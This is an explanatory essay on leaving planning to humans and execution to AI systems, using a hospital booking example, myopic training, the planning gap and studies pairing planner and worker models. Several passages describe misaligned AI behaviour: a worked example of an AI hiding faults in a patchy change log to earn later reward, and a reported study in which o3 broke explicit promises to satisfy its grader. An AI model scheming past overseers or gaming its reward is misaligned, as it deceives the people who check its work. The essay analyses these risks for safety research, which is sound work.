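# Planning-bound and execution-bound work when humans direct AI

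## Humans as planners, AI systems as workers

One proposal for using powerful AI systems safely is to leave the planning to people. A person decides a project's goal and its next step, an AI system carries out that step, and the person looks at the result before choosing the following step. Researchers have proposed several versions since the mid-2010s, mostly because they worried that a capable AI system pursuing a distant goal might reach it by means that nobody had foreseen or could understand.

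One weakness of this arrangement is that people often plan badly. How much this matters depends on the work. Some work is planning-bound, meaning a better plan would add more value than better execution would. Other work is execution-bound, meaning the plan is already good enough, or nearly so, and most of the remaining gains would come from carrying it out well.

### A booking system, step by step

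Suppose a hospital wants new software for booking outpatient appointments. The manager in charge is the planner, and the worker is an AI system that writes software. The planner assigns the worker subgoals, which are intermediate results on the way to a larger goal.

Before any software exists, the manager has to choose a goal. She can aim for fewer missed appointments, shorter waits for a first visit or less work for the switchboard, but these aims can conflict. A clinic that books two patients into one slot loses less time to absentees, but people sit longer in the waiting room when everyone turns up. She decides to reduce missed appointments, to begin with the eye clinic alone and to keep the telephone line open alongside the new website. These decisions are part of the plan, which is the choice of goal, strategy and subgoals.

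Her first subgoal is a calendar of the eye clinic's doctors, rooms and free slots that reproduces last year's appointments without a clash. The AI system's work toward it is execution, meaning the choices and actions by which a worker reaches a given subgoal. The system picks a database layout, decides what to do with records that lack a date, writes the code, discovers that two doctors share a surname and fixes the resulting fault. Some of this work takes considerable skill, and some is planning in the everyday sense, since the system has to split its task into smaller ones and order them. It still counts as execution because it serves a subgoal that someone else set.

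The manager compares the calendar with the old records, accepts it and gives it a score. While checking, she notices that two thirds of the clinic's appointments are follow-up visits, which doctors arrange before the patient leaves the room. A public website would help little with those, so she postpones it and asks instead for a booking screen that a doctor can use in under a minute. Plans in this sense include such changes made during the work.

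The line between planning and execution can be hard to see. Whether to allow double booking looks like a software detail, but it determines who waits, and if the manager doesn't mention it, the AI system will decide it. To the hospital's board, which told the manager to reduce missed appointments, her whole project is execution. So "planning" and "execution" only have a clear meaning relative to a particular handover, and the handover that matters for AI safety is the one between the person and the AI system.

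### Horizon and myopic training

The safety case depends on how the worker was trained. Developers train many current AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a grader (a person or a program) scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training horizon is how far into the future scores count towards the credit an action receives. With a long horizon, an action earns credit for good scores much later in the project, whereas under myopic training it earns credit only for the score on the present step.

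In symbols, ordinary training looks for behaviour that maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the score on the present step, r₂ and r₃ are the scores on the steps after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much the later scores count. Myopic training sets γ to zero.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the AI system could build the eye clinic's calendar with either a full log of every change or a patchy one. With the full log, it earns 8 points now but only 5 on the next subgoal, because the log lets the manager find several faults. With the patchy log, the manager marks it down to 6 now but awards 10 on the next subgoal, because the faults stay hidden. If both steps count in full, the patchy log scores higher, 16 to 13, and it scores higher for any γ above 0.4. If only the present step counts, the full log scores higher, 8 to 6.

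A task with a short horizon in this sense can still be a long job. The AI system may take thousands of separate actions to produce the calendar, and if the grader scores only the finished calendar, training credits all of them with that one score. The system could carry out a scheme within such a step, and larger subgoals give it more opportunity to do so.

The phrase "time horizon" also has a second, unrelated use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long people need to do it, and reports the length at which a given system succeeds half of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that this figure is not the length of time a system can act on its own. The figure measures ability, so a system whose training was myopic could still score very well.

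Short-horizon AI is an AI system trained or used to complete one bounded task, without pursuing results beyond it. Training a system this way gives more assurance than only using it this way, because a system that learned its habits on long projects may keep them when given a small task.

### Why a short horizon might be safer

The patchy log is a small example of what worries safety researchers, a multi-step scheme whose early steps look harmless but bring a benefit later. An overseer who examines each step may find nothing wrong, and waiting for the final result may be no better, since the scheme is what makes the result look good. Closer inspection helps only if the overseer can recognise the scheme, which becomes doubtful once the AI system knows more about the work than the overseer does.

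Myopic training instead removes the incentive to set up later rewards. If a high score on the second subgoal cannot strengthen the behaviour that prepared for it during the first, training does not favour that preparation, whether or not anyone would have caught it. The person has to supply the foresight the project needs by judging in advance which steps will be useful. The AI system then has little reason to learn long strategies that its overseer cannot follow. Changing the incentives does not guarantee good behaviour, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a system can still game the score within a single step.

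### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, described an early version of this arrangement, which he called approval-directed agents. Each agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than a single machine with its own goal. He argued that a system optimised for a bounded task with a bounded time horizon need not try to preserve itself or gather resources, however intelligent it is.

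*The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that was building AI tools for literature review, argued for supervising the process of work instead of its outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought wanted to give people similar grounds for trusting AI systems by splitting long tasks into short ones that each make sense alone.

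In all of these, as in the hospital, a step goes ahead because it makes sense to somebody beforehand, rather than because similar steps have led to high scores in the past. None matches the hospital exactly, though. Christiano's overseer rates actions but doesn't have to think of them. Ought let the AI system divide up tasks itself, reasoning that dividing up a task is just another subtask.

All three proposals predate the present generation of AI systems. Ought already conceded that one can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system on the final result, and in computer vision and language processing, systems built that way had already displaced more structured ones. Leading laboratories have since scaled up reinforcement learning massively, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study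 by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research.

The study shows how such training affected OpenAI's o3. The researchers took versions of the model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. In the late version, the copy whose documents said the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

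So by the end of the run, the model's beliefs about its grader influenced its behavior much more strongly than before. This supports a premise of the human-planner arrangement, that a system may come to aim at whatever its training rewards. It gives less support to the proposed remedy, myopic training, which doesn't remove the incentive to break a promise when doing so helps finish the current task.

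### The price of human planning

The arrangement is meant to be safer because people choose the steps, but this also limits the whole system to those people's judgment. Christiano wrote that an approval-directed system's decisions can be no better than the lesser of the machine's ability and the overseer's, because an action has to look good to both. At chess, such a system would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which are not always good moves.

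Human ability limits only the plan. Execution can exceed human ability as far as the technology allows, but sometimes that will not help. Suppose most of the eye clinic's missed appointments happen because the hospital's letters reach patients after the date of the visit. A faultless booking screen will then hardly change the number. The AI system may have had the evidence since the first subgoal, when it processed a year of records. But the manager never asked about causes, and the AI system's score for the calendar gives no credit for reporting the late letters.

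She could have asked the system to "find the most likely reasons for missed appointments and propose remedies, with costs", which is a good subgoal. Drexler answered the problem along these lines. He argued that competition may force people to hand over fast tactical decisions, as in missile guidance or financial trading, but that strategy leaves time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose among. He also warned that an adviser optimised to produce results may learn to distort the costs and risks, because it has to get its advice accepted. He proposed optimising advice for how well things would go if the client followed it. Manipulation would not improve that measure, because it does not depend on how likely the client is to follow the advice.

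This helps a good deal but does not remove the limit. The manager no longer has to invent the best plan, but she still has to recognise it on the list, and she will choose a plan whose merits she can see over one whose merits she misses. Somebody also has to score the adviser. If the score is the manager's opinion of the proposals, the adviser will be rewarded for being persuasive. Using next year's attendance figures instead would extend the training horizon to a year, which removes part of the reason for the arrangement.

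Leaving the planning to people loses nothing where they are still the better planners, and on some tasks they seem to be. METR's capability update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities that bear on AI research as also getting harder to measure. The update included tasks that call for judgement, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives two of the results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these are two tasks from one organisation's tests, and the models are changing quickly.

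Researchers also disagree about how much a better planner could gain. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect superior intelligence to bring diminishing returns in long-term strategy, because the world is too unpredictable to reward very elaborate plans. If they are right, having humans do the planning may sacrifice little performance even after AI systems become better planners.

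Having a human do the planning probably harms results more in some kinds of work than in others. Where any competent manager would set much the same subgoals, it does almost no harm, and the quality of the result depends on the AI system's skill. The eye clinic was different because the right subgoal concerned the post, and nobody had thought of it. Which kinds of work are more like the eye clinic, and how could one tell before the work is done?

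## What makes work planning-bound or execution-bound

To compare the gain from a better plan with the gain from better execution, let V(p, e) be the value of a result, where p is the quality of the plan and e is the quality of the execution. The unit can be money, lives saved or points from a panel of judges, as long as it stays the same throughout.

Here are two projects with invented numbers. A software firm wants to port a program, which means rewriting it in another programming language without changing its behavior. A drug company wants a new medicine, and the largest decision in its plan is the choice of target, the molecule in the body that the drug will act on.

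| | Porting a program | Developing a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, best execution | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary plan, best execution | 90 | 20 |
| Best plan, ordinary execution | 40 | 70 |
| Ordinary plan, ordinary execution | 36 | 14 |

The old program already determines almost everything the new one must do, so the firm loses only 10 points with an ordinary plan. It loses 60 with ordinary execution, because a port full of small faults is of little use. At the drug company, excellent chemistry on the wrong molecule is worth 20 points, while ordinary chemistry on the right one is worth 70. Suppose both organisations are ordinary at both planning and execution. A better plan would add 4 points to the port and better execution would add 54, so the port is execution-bound. For the drug, a better plan would add 56 points and better execution would add 6, so it is planning-bound.

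The better plan adds 4 points to the port when the programmers are ordinary and 10 when they are excellent, so the plan's share of the value depends on how good the execution is. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, gives a single figure for each improvement by averaging what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. By this measure, the plan accounts for 7 of the 64 points between the worst port and the best, and execution accounts for 57. For the drug, the plan accounts for 68 points and execution for 18.

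In these examples good planning and good execution amplify each other, but one can also make up for the other. Ulrich and Pearson (1993), in *Does Product Design Really Determine 80% of Manufacturing Cost?*, made the same kind of table for products. They took apart 18 drip coffee makers that brew equally good coffee and estimated what each would cost to make in six hypothetical plants. In a badly run plant in an expensive country, replacing the costliest design, a Krups, with one like a certain Rowenta would cut the cost of each machine from $14.54 to $9.72, a saving of $4.82. In a well-run plant in a cheap country, the same redesign would save only $3.08, because the bad design wastes less there.

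*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) also separates the two abilities, in a model where someone improves a product round by round. Skill at implementation raises M, the net benefit of each improvement. "Opportunity judgment" is γ, the probability of noticing something worth improving in a given round, and the work stops the first time the person notices nothing. The expected total benefit is γM/(1 − γ). Doubling M doubles that total, while raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles it, from 4M to 9M. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a modest difference in judgement could outweigh a large difference in skill when γ is high, and that the reverse could happen when γ is low.

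### Five readings of "it is mostly the plan"

Someone who says that a kind of work is mostly about the plan may mean any of five things:

- plans account for most of the variation in outcomes;
- a better plan would add more than better execution;
- planning takes most of the working time;
- most failures begin with the plan;
- planning is the harder part.

People often support one of these claims with evidence for another. Engineers commonly say that design determines about 80% of what a product costs to make, and Ulrich and Pearson looked for the origin of this figure. They traced a textbook's version, 70%, to an internal study at Ford, which a Ford employee dismissed as an informal survey. Another supposed source was a study of 2,000 part drawings at Rolls-Royce, in which engineers found that 80% of the opportunities to reduce cost required a change to a part's design. That finding does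 not measure what share of the cost the design determines.

Variation in outcomes depends on who is in the sample. If a firm's ten project leaders all learned the same method and plan almost equally well, while its programmers range from poor to superb, nearly all the variation between its projects will come from execution. This is true even if a leader with a different method would improve every project. Geneticists have argued for decades over the same problem, because the percentage of variation in a trait that genes account for depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 text, addressed the difficulty of dividing variation in this way.

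The coffee maker example shows that such a verdict can easily change depending on which plants are included, even when the same 18 designs are compared. Across all six plants, design made slightly less difference to cost than manufacturing did. But for a firm that owned two particular plants and could realistically add a third, the manufacturing range would be 31% of the average cost and the design range would be 48%.

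Time and spending can also mislead about whether work is planning-bound or execution-bound. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave planning to one AI model and execution to another, and tried replacing a small model with a larger one in each role. On questions about patients' records, execution typically cost about twice as much as planning, yet the larger planner raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, on the Shapley average, and the larger executor raised it by 3. Execution cost more than planning in all five fields they tested, but in two of them upgrading the planner helped more than upgrading the executor. Spending was still some guide, since the tasks on which execution took the greatest share of the money were also ones where a better executor helped more.

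Counts of failures are biased towards those that leave a record. The eye clinic's software would log every crashed booking screen, but not the manager's mistake in choosing the wrong problem. In *The Execution Trap*, the management scholar Martin (2010) observes that leaders almost always blame a company's poor results on flawed execution, regardless of who made the bad choices. Some failures fit neither category, as when a capable worker departs from a sound plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) therefore scores the quality of an AI agent's plan separately from how closely the agent follows it.

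The difficulty of a task doesn't determine how much it contributes to the result, though people may be most tempted to judge by difficulty because they tend to admire whatever is hard. Reproducing every rounding error of an old program can be the hardest part of a port and still be worth nothing if no customer relies on those errors. At the eye clinic, telling the post room to send letters a week earlier would have taken no skill and prevented most of the missed appointments.

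Planning-bound and execution-bound work are defined by the gain from the next improvement because the decision is whether to change planners. If people keep the planning when a better planner is available, they give up the gain a better plan would have brought. How long or difficult the planning is matters to that decision only through its effect on this gain.

This reading also has a weakness, because someone has to decide how large the "next improvement" is. Comparing a small improvement in planning with a huge one in execution will make almost any work look execution-bound. The improvements can differ in cost too, and Ulrich and Pearson warn that a firm should weigh the investment as well as the saving. For the choice between human and AI planners, the natural comparison is between replacing the current planner with the best available one and replacing the current worker with the best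 available one.

### The planning gap, and when it is costly

The planning gap is the value lost because the human plan is worse than the best plan another available planner would have chosen, with execution held fixed. In symbols it is

V(p\*, e) − V(pₕ, e)

where pₕ is the human plan and p\* the best plan that another available planner would have chosen. If the human plan is at least as good, the gap is zero. The other planner might be an AI system, but it might also be a more experienced colleague.

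Suppose the drug company's workers are excellent but its choice of target is ordinary, so the result is worth 20. If another planner would have found the best target, worth 100, the gap is 80. If the best of the other planners would only have found a target worth 35, the gap is 15, even though the choice of target matters just as much. Since anyone may guess right once, the comparison should use the other planner's average result over many such choices, based only on what could have been known at the time.

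Leaving the subgoals to people therefore loses much value only when three conditions hold. The value of the result must depend heavily on the plan, some available planner must be able to choose a better plan than the person does, and correctability must be low, meaning that a bad plan is discovered late or is hard to change. The first two conditions create a large initial gap in value between the person's plan and the better one, and the third determines how much of that gap remains at the end.

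Work can be planning-bound even when no available planner can improve the result much. In a lottery with a fixed prize, the choice of ticket decides whether the buyer gets everything or nothing. In hindsight a better choice would have been worth a fortune, so the work is planning-bound by definition. But no available planner picks winning numbers more often than any other, so the planning gap is zero. Ulrich and Pearson give the example of an electrical component that, for physical reasons, must contain a certain amount of gold. The design then fixes most of the cost, but the designers can do little about it, and the firm might gain more from skilful trading on the gold market. The same may be partly true of long-range strategy, if events are as hard to predict as Barak and Edelman think.

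Coffee makers do meet this second condition. The later *Assessing the Importance of Design Through Product Archaeology* (Ulrich and Pearson, 1998) finds that differences in design alone produce a range of costs equal to about half the average cost. Ulrich and Pearson think the most plausible explanation is that some firms had more capable development teams. If so, an existing planner could have made a better plan, and several firms had higher costs because they didn't have that planner.

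A bridge also meets the first two conditions. A bad design can waste a great deal of money or kill people, and some engineers are much better at design than others. Once the bridge is built, changing the design is very expensive, and the bridge may stand for a century. But engineers can calculate the loads, test a model in a wind tunnel and have a second firm check the drawings before construction, so they can catch many bad designs when fixing them only means changing the drawings. These checks mostly show whether the bridge will stand. The plan also includes the decision to build a bridge there rather than run a ferry, which a wind tunnel can't test.

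A mistake in a reversible product change does little damage, even after release. An online shop can show half its visitors a new order of search results, compare sales after a week and restore the old order in a minute. An AI system might well have proposed a better order at the start, but the shop loses only the difference in sales from half its visitors for one week. This applies only to effects that appear within the week. If the new order gradually makes customers distrust the shop, a week of sales won't show it, and rebuilding their trust will take much longer than changing the page back.

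Choosing a drug target plausibly meets all three conditions, since a company may work for years before learning that it chose the wrong molecule. The eye clinic is in between. It probably meets the first two conditions, but the hospital would see from attendance figures within months that the booking screen had made little difference, and by then it would have lost a few hundred appointments and the money it spent on software.

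### When one person's plan is another's execution

A serious objection is that the boundary between planning and execution depends on the level at which one looks, as it did with the hospital's board and its manager. A director who asked for a faster search engine sees the choice of algorithm as execution, but the programmer who has to divide the coding among colleagues sees it as planning.

Martin argues this point most strongly. As a young consultant in the early 1980s, he shadowed Mary, the best teller in her branch of a large bank. She had noticed that some customers wanted speed, some wanted financial advice and some mostly wanted to chat, and she served them differently. She kept her own card files on the accounts of those who wanted advice. None of this was in the bank's manual. Martin concludes that everyone in an organisation, from the chief executive to the teller, makes choices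 under constraints, so no line separates those who make strategy from those who execute it. He calls the distinction pointless and says it does damage, because employees who are supposed only to execute stop passing on what they know. He has kept this view, though in *PTW/PI All-Stars Book Club* he grants that every business school teaches the distinction and that some of his most respected friends disagree with him.

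Mary's story shows that workers make choices, but planning can still be distinguished from execution by who sets which subgoal. The plan was whatever the bank's managers settled in the manual they gave tellers, and execution was whatever Mary settled for herself, including her system of three kinds of customer. One can then ask how the branch would have done with a different manual and the same Mary, or with the same manual and a different teller, and the answers differ. A programmer choosing an algorithm is both executing the director's plan and making a plan for colleagues.

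Martin also argues that a strategy with poor results cannot have been brilliant, because a strategy is meant to produce results. In the invented port, the best plan is worth 40 with ordinary programmers, while an ordinary plan is worth 90 with excellent ones. Judged by these results alone, the better plan looks much worse. Its quality becomes clear only when different programmers carry it out and it produces 100. Martin is right that one cannot tell from a single failure whether the plan or the execution was at fault. He could add that a plan is bad for an organisation if none of the available workers can carry it out, even if it might do well elsewhere.

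If we accept this reply, we can't call a whole profession planning-bound without saying where the person hands over to the AI. An AI system given the subgoal "port this program" has mostly execution left to do. If the subgoal is "make our product faster", the system also decides whether porting is a good idea. If a person dictates each function and data structure, they make many choices the system would otherwise have made, and their mistakes in those choices limit the result. Smaller subgoals leave an AI system less room for schemes of its own, but they also require good human planning over more of the work.

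### Pairing every planner with every worker

A crossed experiment would measure V(p, e) directly. Each of several planners would plan the same task, and each of several workers would carry out every plan. The results form a table with a row for each planner and a column for each worker. Each column shows how much a better plan adds when the worker stays the same, and each row shows how much a better worker adds when the plan stays the same. The table also shows whether the best planner for one worker is the best for another.

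Having every person carry out every plan is rarely feasible. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers in language processing. Each idea was written by either a human expert or an AI model, and the researchers spent an average of 103 hours each turning theirs into experiments and a short paper. If all 43 had carried out all 43 ideas, the study would have needed 1,849 projects and about 190,000 hours, roughly a century of full-time work for one person. The later projects would also no longer have been a fair test of the plan, because researchers would have applied what they learned from earlier ideas on the same topic.

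Having experts rate the plans without executing them takes less work, but the same study suggests that such ratings may be unreliable. Reviewers rated the AI model's ideas higher overall than the human ones before execution (5.4 to 4.6 on a ten-point scale), but lower afterwards (3.4 to 4.0). With so few projects, that final difference could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores was statistically clear. The result about AI ideas may not hold for newer models, since the study used an early one by present standards. Ratings of plans will probably remain a poor guide to results, since on most measures the scores before execution only weakly predicted the scores after it.

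Records from real organisations don't fill the table either. Companies don't assign managers to teams at random, and they often promote people for being good workers, so the managers we can observe are an unrepresentative sample. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment on 555 participants, in which each manager led four different three-person groups chosen at random. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a group's performance by 0.28 standard deviations, and the same improvement in the workers' average skill raised it by 0.26. Good managers in the experiment helped more by monitoring and motivating people than by deciding who should do what, so the similar effects aren't good evidence that planning and execution matter equally. AI workers need little motivating, so the result may apply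 more to managing people than to choosing subgoals for machines.

AI models make the full crossing affordable. Jiang and colleagues paired four commercial models in all 16 combinations, in five fields, with further pairings of smaller models. The small-to-large comparisons gave these average gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Field | Better planner | Better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' records | 29.0 | 3.0 |
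| Repairing software | 20.0 | −0.5 |
| General tool use | −1.5 | 12.6 |
| Competition mathematics | −3.1 | 28.1 |
| Financial documents | −5.7 | 34.3 |

The large contrast between the first row and the last makes sense, because a question about a patient's record mostly requires picking the right request to the hospital's database, while the financial questions require a long search through documents. The verdicts held up fairly well when the researchers used other pairs of models, but for software the better worker then mattered too, adding 22.6 points compared with 25.3 for the better planner. An earlier benchmark, *PEAR* (2025), found the planner more important in general. With a weak planner, success was only about 30% even when the worker was stronger, whereas a weak worker under a strong planner still reached about 50%. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that *PEAR*'s finding depended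 partly on the tasks it used.

Their table for software also shows that p depends partly on the model that carries out the plan. With GLM-5.1 as the worker, plans by Claude Opus 4.6 led to success on 32% of the tasks, and plans by GPT-OSS-20B, a far weaker model, on 72%. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the worker, Claude's plans did better, 60% to 56%. The wording of the plans may be part of the reason. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of three models on 158 difficult web tasks and found that some workers did better with a checklist and others with a plan in prose. The best pair used one model to plan and another to act, but it solved only about a tenth of the tasks at least once in five attempts, so a few tasks either way could change the ranking. A planning gap measured with one worker may not carry over to another, which is why the gap's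 definition holds execution fixed.

All these experiments leave out much of what a human planner does. The goal comes with the task, so nobody can choose the wrong problem, as the eye clinic's manager did. The plans are also fixed. Si and colleagues forbade substantial changes to an idea during the work, and Zambrano and colleagues had the planner write the plan once, from the first screen. Jiang and colleagues asked for plans that specified even the exact tool and its settings, so that the worker would need no judgement. A person who looks at each result before setting the next subgoal can repair a poor start, so experiments with fixed plans probably overstate how much a poor start harms the outcome.

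Cheap AI workers could remove some of these limits. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had people lead groups of AI agents and found that the leaders' scores strongly predicted how much they improved groups of humans. Researchers can give every leader identical AI agents, so they no longer need hundreds of volunteers to compare human planners while holding the workers constant. The system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) takes a batch of research ideas in ordinary language, writes the code, runs the experiments and scores each idea. The paper compares models that carried out their own ideas with the same models when GPT-5 carried out the ideas, which is one column of the crossed table. Such a system can quickly fill the rest where a computer can run and score the work. For a bridge, a drug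 or a hospital's choice of problem, getting a score still takes months or years.

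## How cheap execution changes the value of planning

Cheap AI workers could make a good plan worth more or less. Someone who keeps having good ideas can profit from carrying out each of them, which makes good planning more valuable. But someone whose ideas are mostly bad can also afford to try them all and keep whichever works, which reduces the advantage of planning well.

### Why better tools favour good judgement

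The model by Agrawal and colleagues, the source of the formula γM/(1 − γ) above, explains how cheap execution can favour people with good ideas. Let V be the benefit that a designer can expect at the start of a round. With probability γ, her opportunity judgment, she gains M, the value of an improvement minus the cost of her effort, and is back where she started, with a further V to expect. Otherwise the work ends. So V = γ(M + V), which gives

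V = γM/(1 − γ).

A designer with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, a designer with 0.8 makes four, and a designer with 0.9 makes nine. Suppose all three now get software that doubles M:

| γ | Total before | Total with the software | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | M | 2M | M |
| 0.8 | 4M | 8M | 4M |
| 0.9 | 9M | 18M | 9M |

Everyone's total doubles, but the best judge gains nine times as much as the worst. If the designer with 0.8 is in charge when the one with 0.9 is available, the planning gap grows from 5M to 10M, even though neither designer plans differently.

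By contrast, the software reduces the effect of differences in skill. In the version of the model that Agrawal and colleagues use for wages, a tool of quality θ adds θ/s to M, where s is the worker's skill at implementation, so someone with half the skill gets twice the help. A tool might raise M from 1 to 1.2 for a skilled worker and from 0.5 to 0.9 for a worker half as skilled. If skill varies enough compared with judgement, improving tools first narrow the differences between people's results and later widen them again. If everyone has the same skill, which is close to the case when people all direct the same AI system, the differences only widen.

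Most of the studies Agrawal and colleagues review found that AI tools helped the least experienced workers most, in fields such as call centres and programming, which fits the early narrowing of the gap between workers. There is less evidence on judgement. In a university debating contest, an AI tool made the weaker debaters clearer but helped the stronger ones with refutation and credibility. In Kenya, AI business advice did not help the small firms that were already doing worst.

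The ninefold advantage generously assumes that every improvement is worth the same, however many came before it, and that later gains count in full. If a gain one round later counts only 90% as much, the totals before the software are 0.9M, 2.9M and 4.7M, and the best judge gains about five times as much as the worst. The fuller model includes this kind of discounting and lets opportunities become rarer as the work goes on. But a poor judge in the model merely stops too early and never spends months improving the wrong thing, as the eye clinic's manager did with her booking screen, so the model may understate the harm poor judgement does.

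### If the tool has judgement too

Agrawal and colleagues assume in their simple version that the tool leaves γ unchanged. That is reasonable for software that only draws what the designer asks for, but less so for an AI system that can suggest improvements. Suppose the AI system finds half of the opportunities that each designer misses. Their γ then rises to 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95, and their totals, at the old M, rise to 3M, 9M and 19M. The weakest judge's total triples while the strongest's roughly doubles, but the strongest still gains more in absolute terms. If the AI system had a γ of 0.9 by itself and all three designers only followed its suggestions, they would all end up with 9M because the AI system would be doing the planning.

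Agrawal and colleagues compare human control with full automation, assuming that an automated system's judgement is at best equal to the person's, because its makers have to fix it in advance and can't foresee every situation. Even a small loss of judgement can greatly reduce the total. If the person's γ is 0.9 and the system has 90% of her chance of noticing something, its γ is 0.81 and its total is 4.3M instead of 9M. They conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, since the tools amplify the person's better judgement.

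But this assumption sets the planning gap to zero. If an AI system notices opportunities more reliably than the person does, the same formula implies the opposite, and every improvement in execution increases the loss from leaving her in charge.

### Knowing what to do with a result

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish noticing an opportunity from knowing how to use what comes of it. They call the second ability payoff judgment and write it as α. In their example, a doctor diagnoses one of two diseases and then, with probability α, can identify a treatment for it. Suppose treating the right disease is worth 10 points, treating the wrong one loses 5 and doing nothing is worth 0. If her diagnoses are right 70% of the time, each patient she treats gains 5.5 points on average. With an AI tool that raises her accuracy to 90%, the gain is 8.5. The tool therefore adds an average of 2.7 points per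 patient for a doctor who can identify a treatment nine times in ten, but only 0.9 for one who can do so three times in ten.

In this example the tool and payoff judgment are complements, but only because the diagnoses became more accurate. A tool also gives people a reason to try less hard, and in the general model they may reduce their effort so much that they succeed less often. Suppose a success is worth 10 points to a woman who can make full use of it. Without the tool she succeeds 80% of the time, and her effort subtracts 3 points. With the tool she succeeds 75% of the time, and her effort subtracts 1 point. Her net benefit rises from 5 to 6.5. A colleague who puts in the same effort but can use only half of his successes goes from 1 to 2.75. He gains more than she does because the lost successes were worth less to him. A manager with excellent judgment could be in the woman's position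 if she stops reading an AI system's reports closely because they are usually right.

### Who should decide in a team

Agrawal and colleagues also consider a team in which one member is better at noticing opportunities and the other at judging payoffs. Whoever controls the work decides how much effort goes into each improvement, and every message between the two reduces the net gain. If the payoff specialist has control, the opportunity specialist must report every opportunity. If the opportunity specialist has control, the two need to talk only after an attempt succeeds. At a 20% success rate, this eliminates four fifths of the messages. But because each success then requires a message, the net gain from succeeding is smaller, and the opportunity specialist has less reason to try hard.

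Better tools reduce differences in implementation skill, and those differences may be why a particular person was in charge. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect control to move towards people with better judgement, as it moved from typesetters to editors with desktop publishing. They don't claim this always happens. In their worked example, the quality of the tool doesn't affect who should have control, and they think that once nearly every attempt succeeds, small advantages in skill or coordination might again determine who should have it.

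The model assumes that both specialists in the team want the project to succeed, so it can't be used to decide what a firm should do when the better judge is an AI system whose aims nobody can check. Its treatment of messages still applies. If an AI system notices opportunities as it works and a person decides which to pursue, every suggestion takes some of her time, and faster execution produces more suggestions without giving her more hours to read them.

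### When setting the direction is the slow part

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, described a similar problem in machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve this share but could hardly cut it to a third, so extra processors could make the whole machine at most five to seven times as fast. His paper contains no equations, but the argument became known as Amdahl's law:

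speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and the rest of the work becomes N times as fast.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 5 for setting the direction and 95 for carrying it out. If execution becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days. If execution becomes a hundred times as fast, the project takes just under 6 days, most of it spent setting the direction. Even instant execution would leave those 5 days, so faster execution alone can't make the project more than 20 times as fast.

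Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people usually give a faster machine a bigger problem rather than the same one. At Sandia National Laboratories, his group ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, which would have limited the speed-up on a problem of fixed size to between about 110 and 200 times. The group enlarged the problems to suit the machine and achieved a speed-up of more than 1,000 times, compared with the time a single processor would have needed for the enlarged problems.

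A manager could likewise spend her usual 5 days on direction and have AI systems do a hundred times as much work in the other 95. But each day of direction would then have to cover a hundred times as much work. She would have to either set much larger subgoals, which would leave the AI systems more of the choices and more room for schemes of their own, or set a hundred times as many small ones. With small subgoals, the time she needs for direction would grow with the project, and Amdahl's limit would apply again.

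In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With the full range of tools, developers recorded 180% more bundles of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. The study's preferred explanation is that people still have to review and launch the software. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, so extra code makes up poorly for a shortage of human effort. If 1% more code initially raised the output of the next stage by 0.5%, then at that elasticity, and with human effort fixed, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that output by only 26%.

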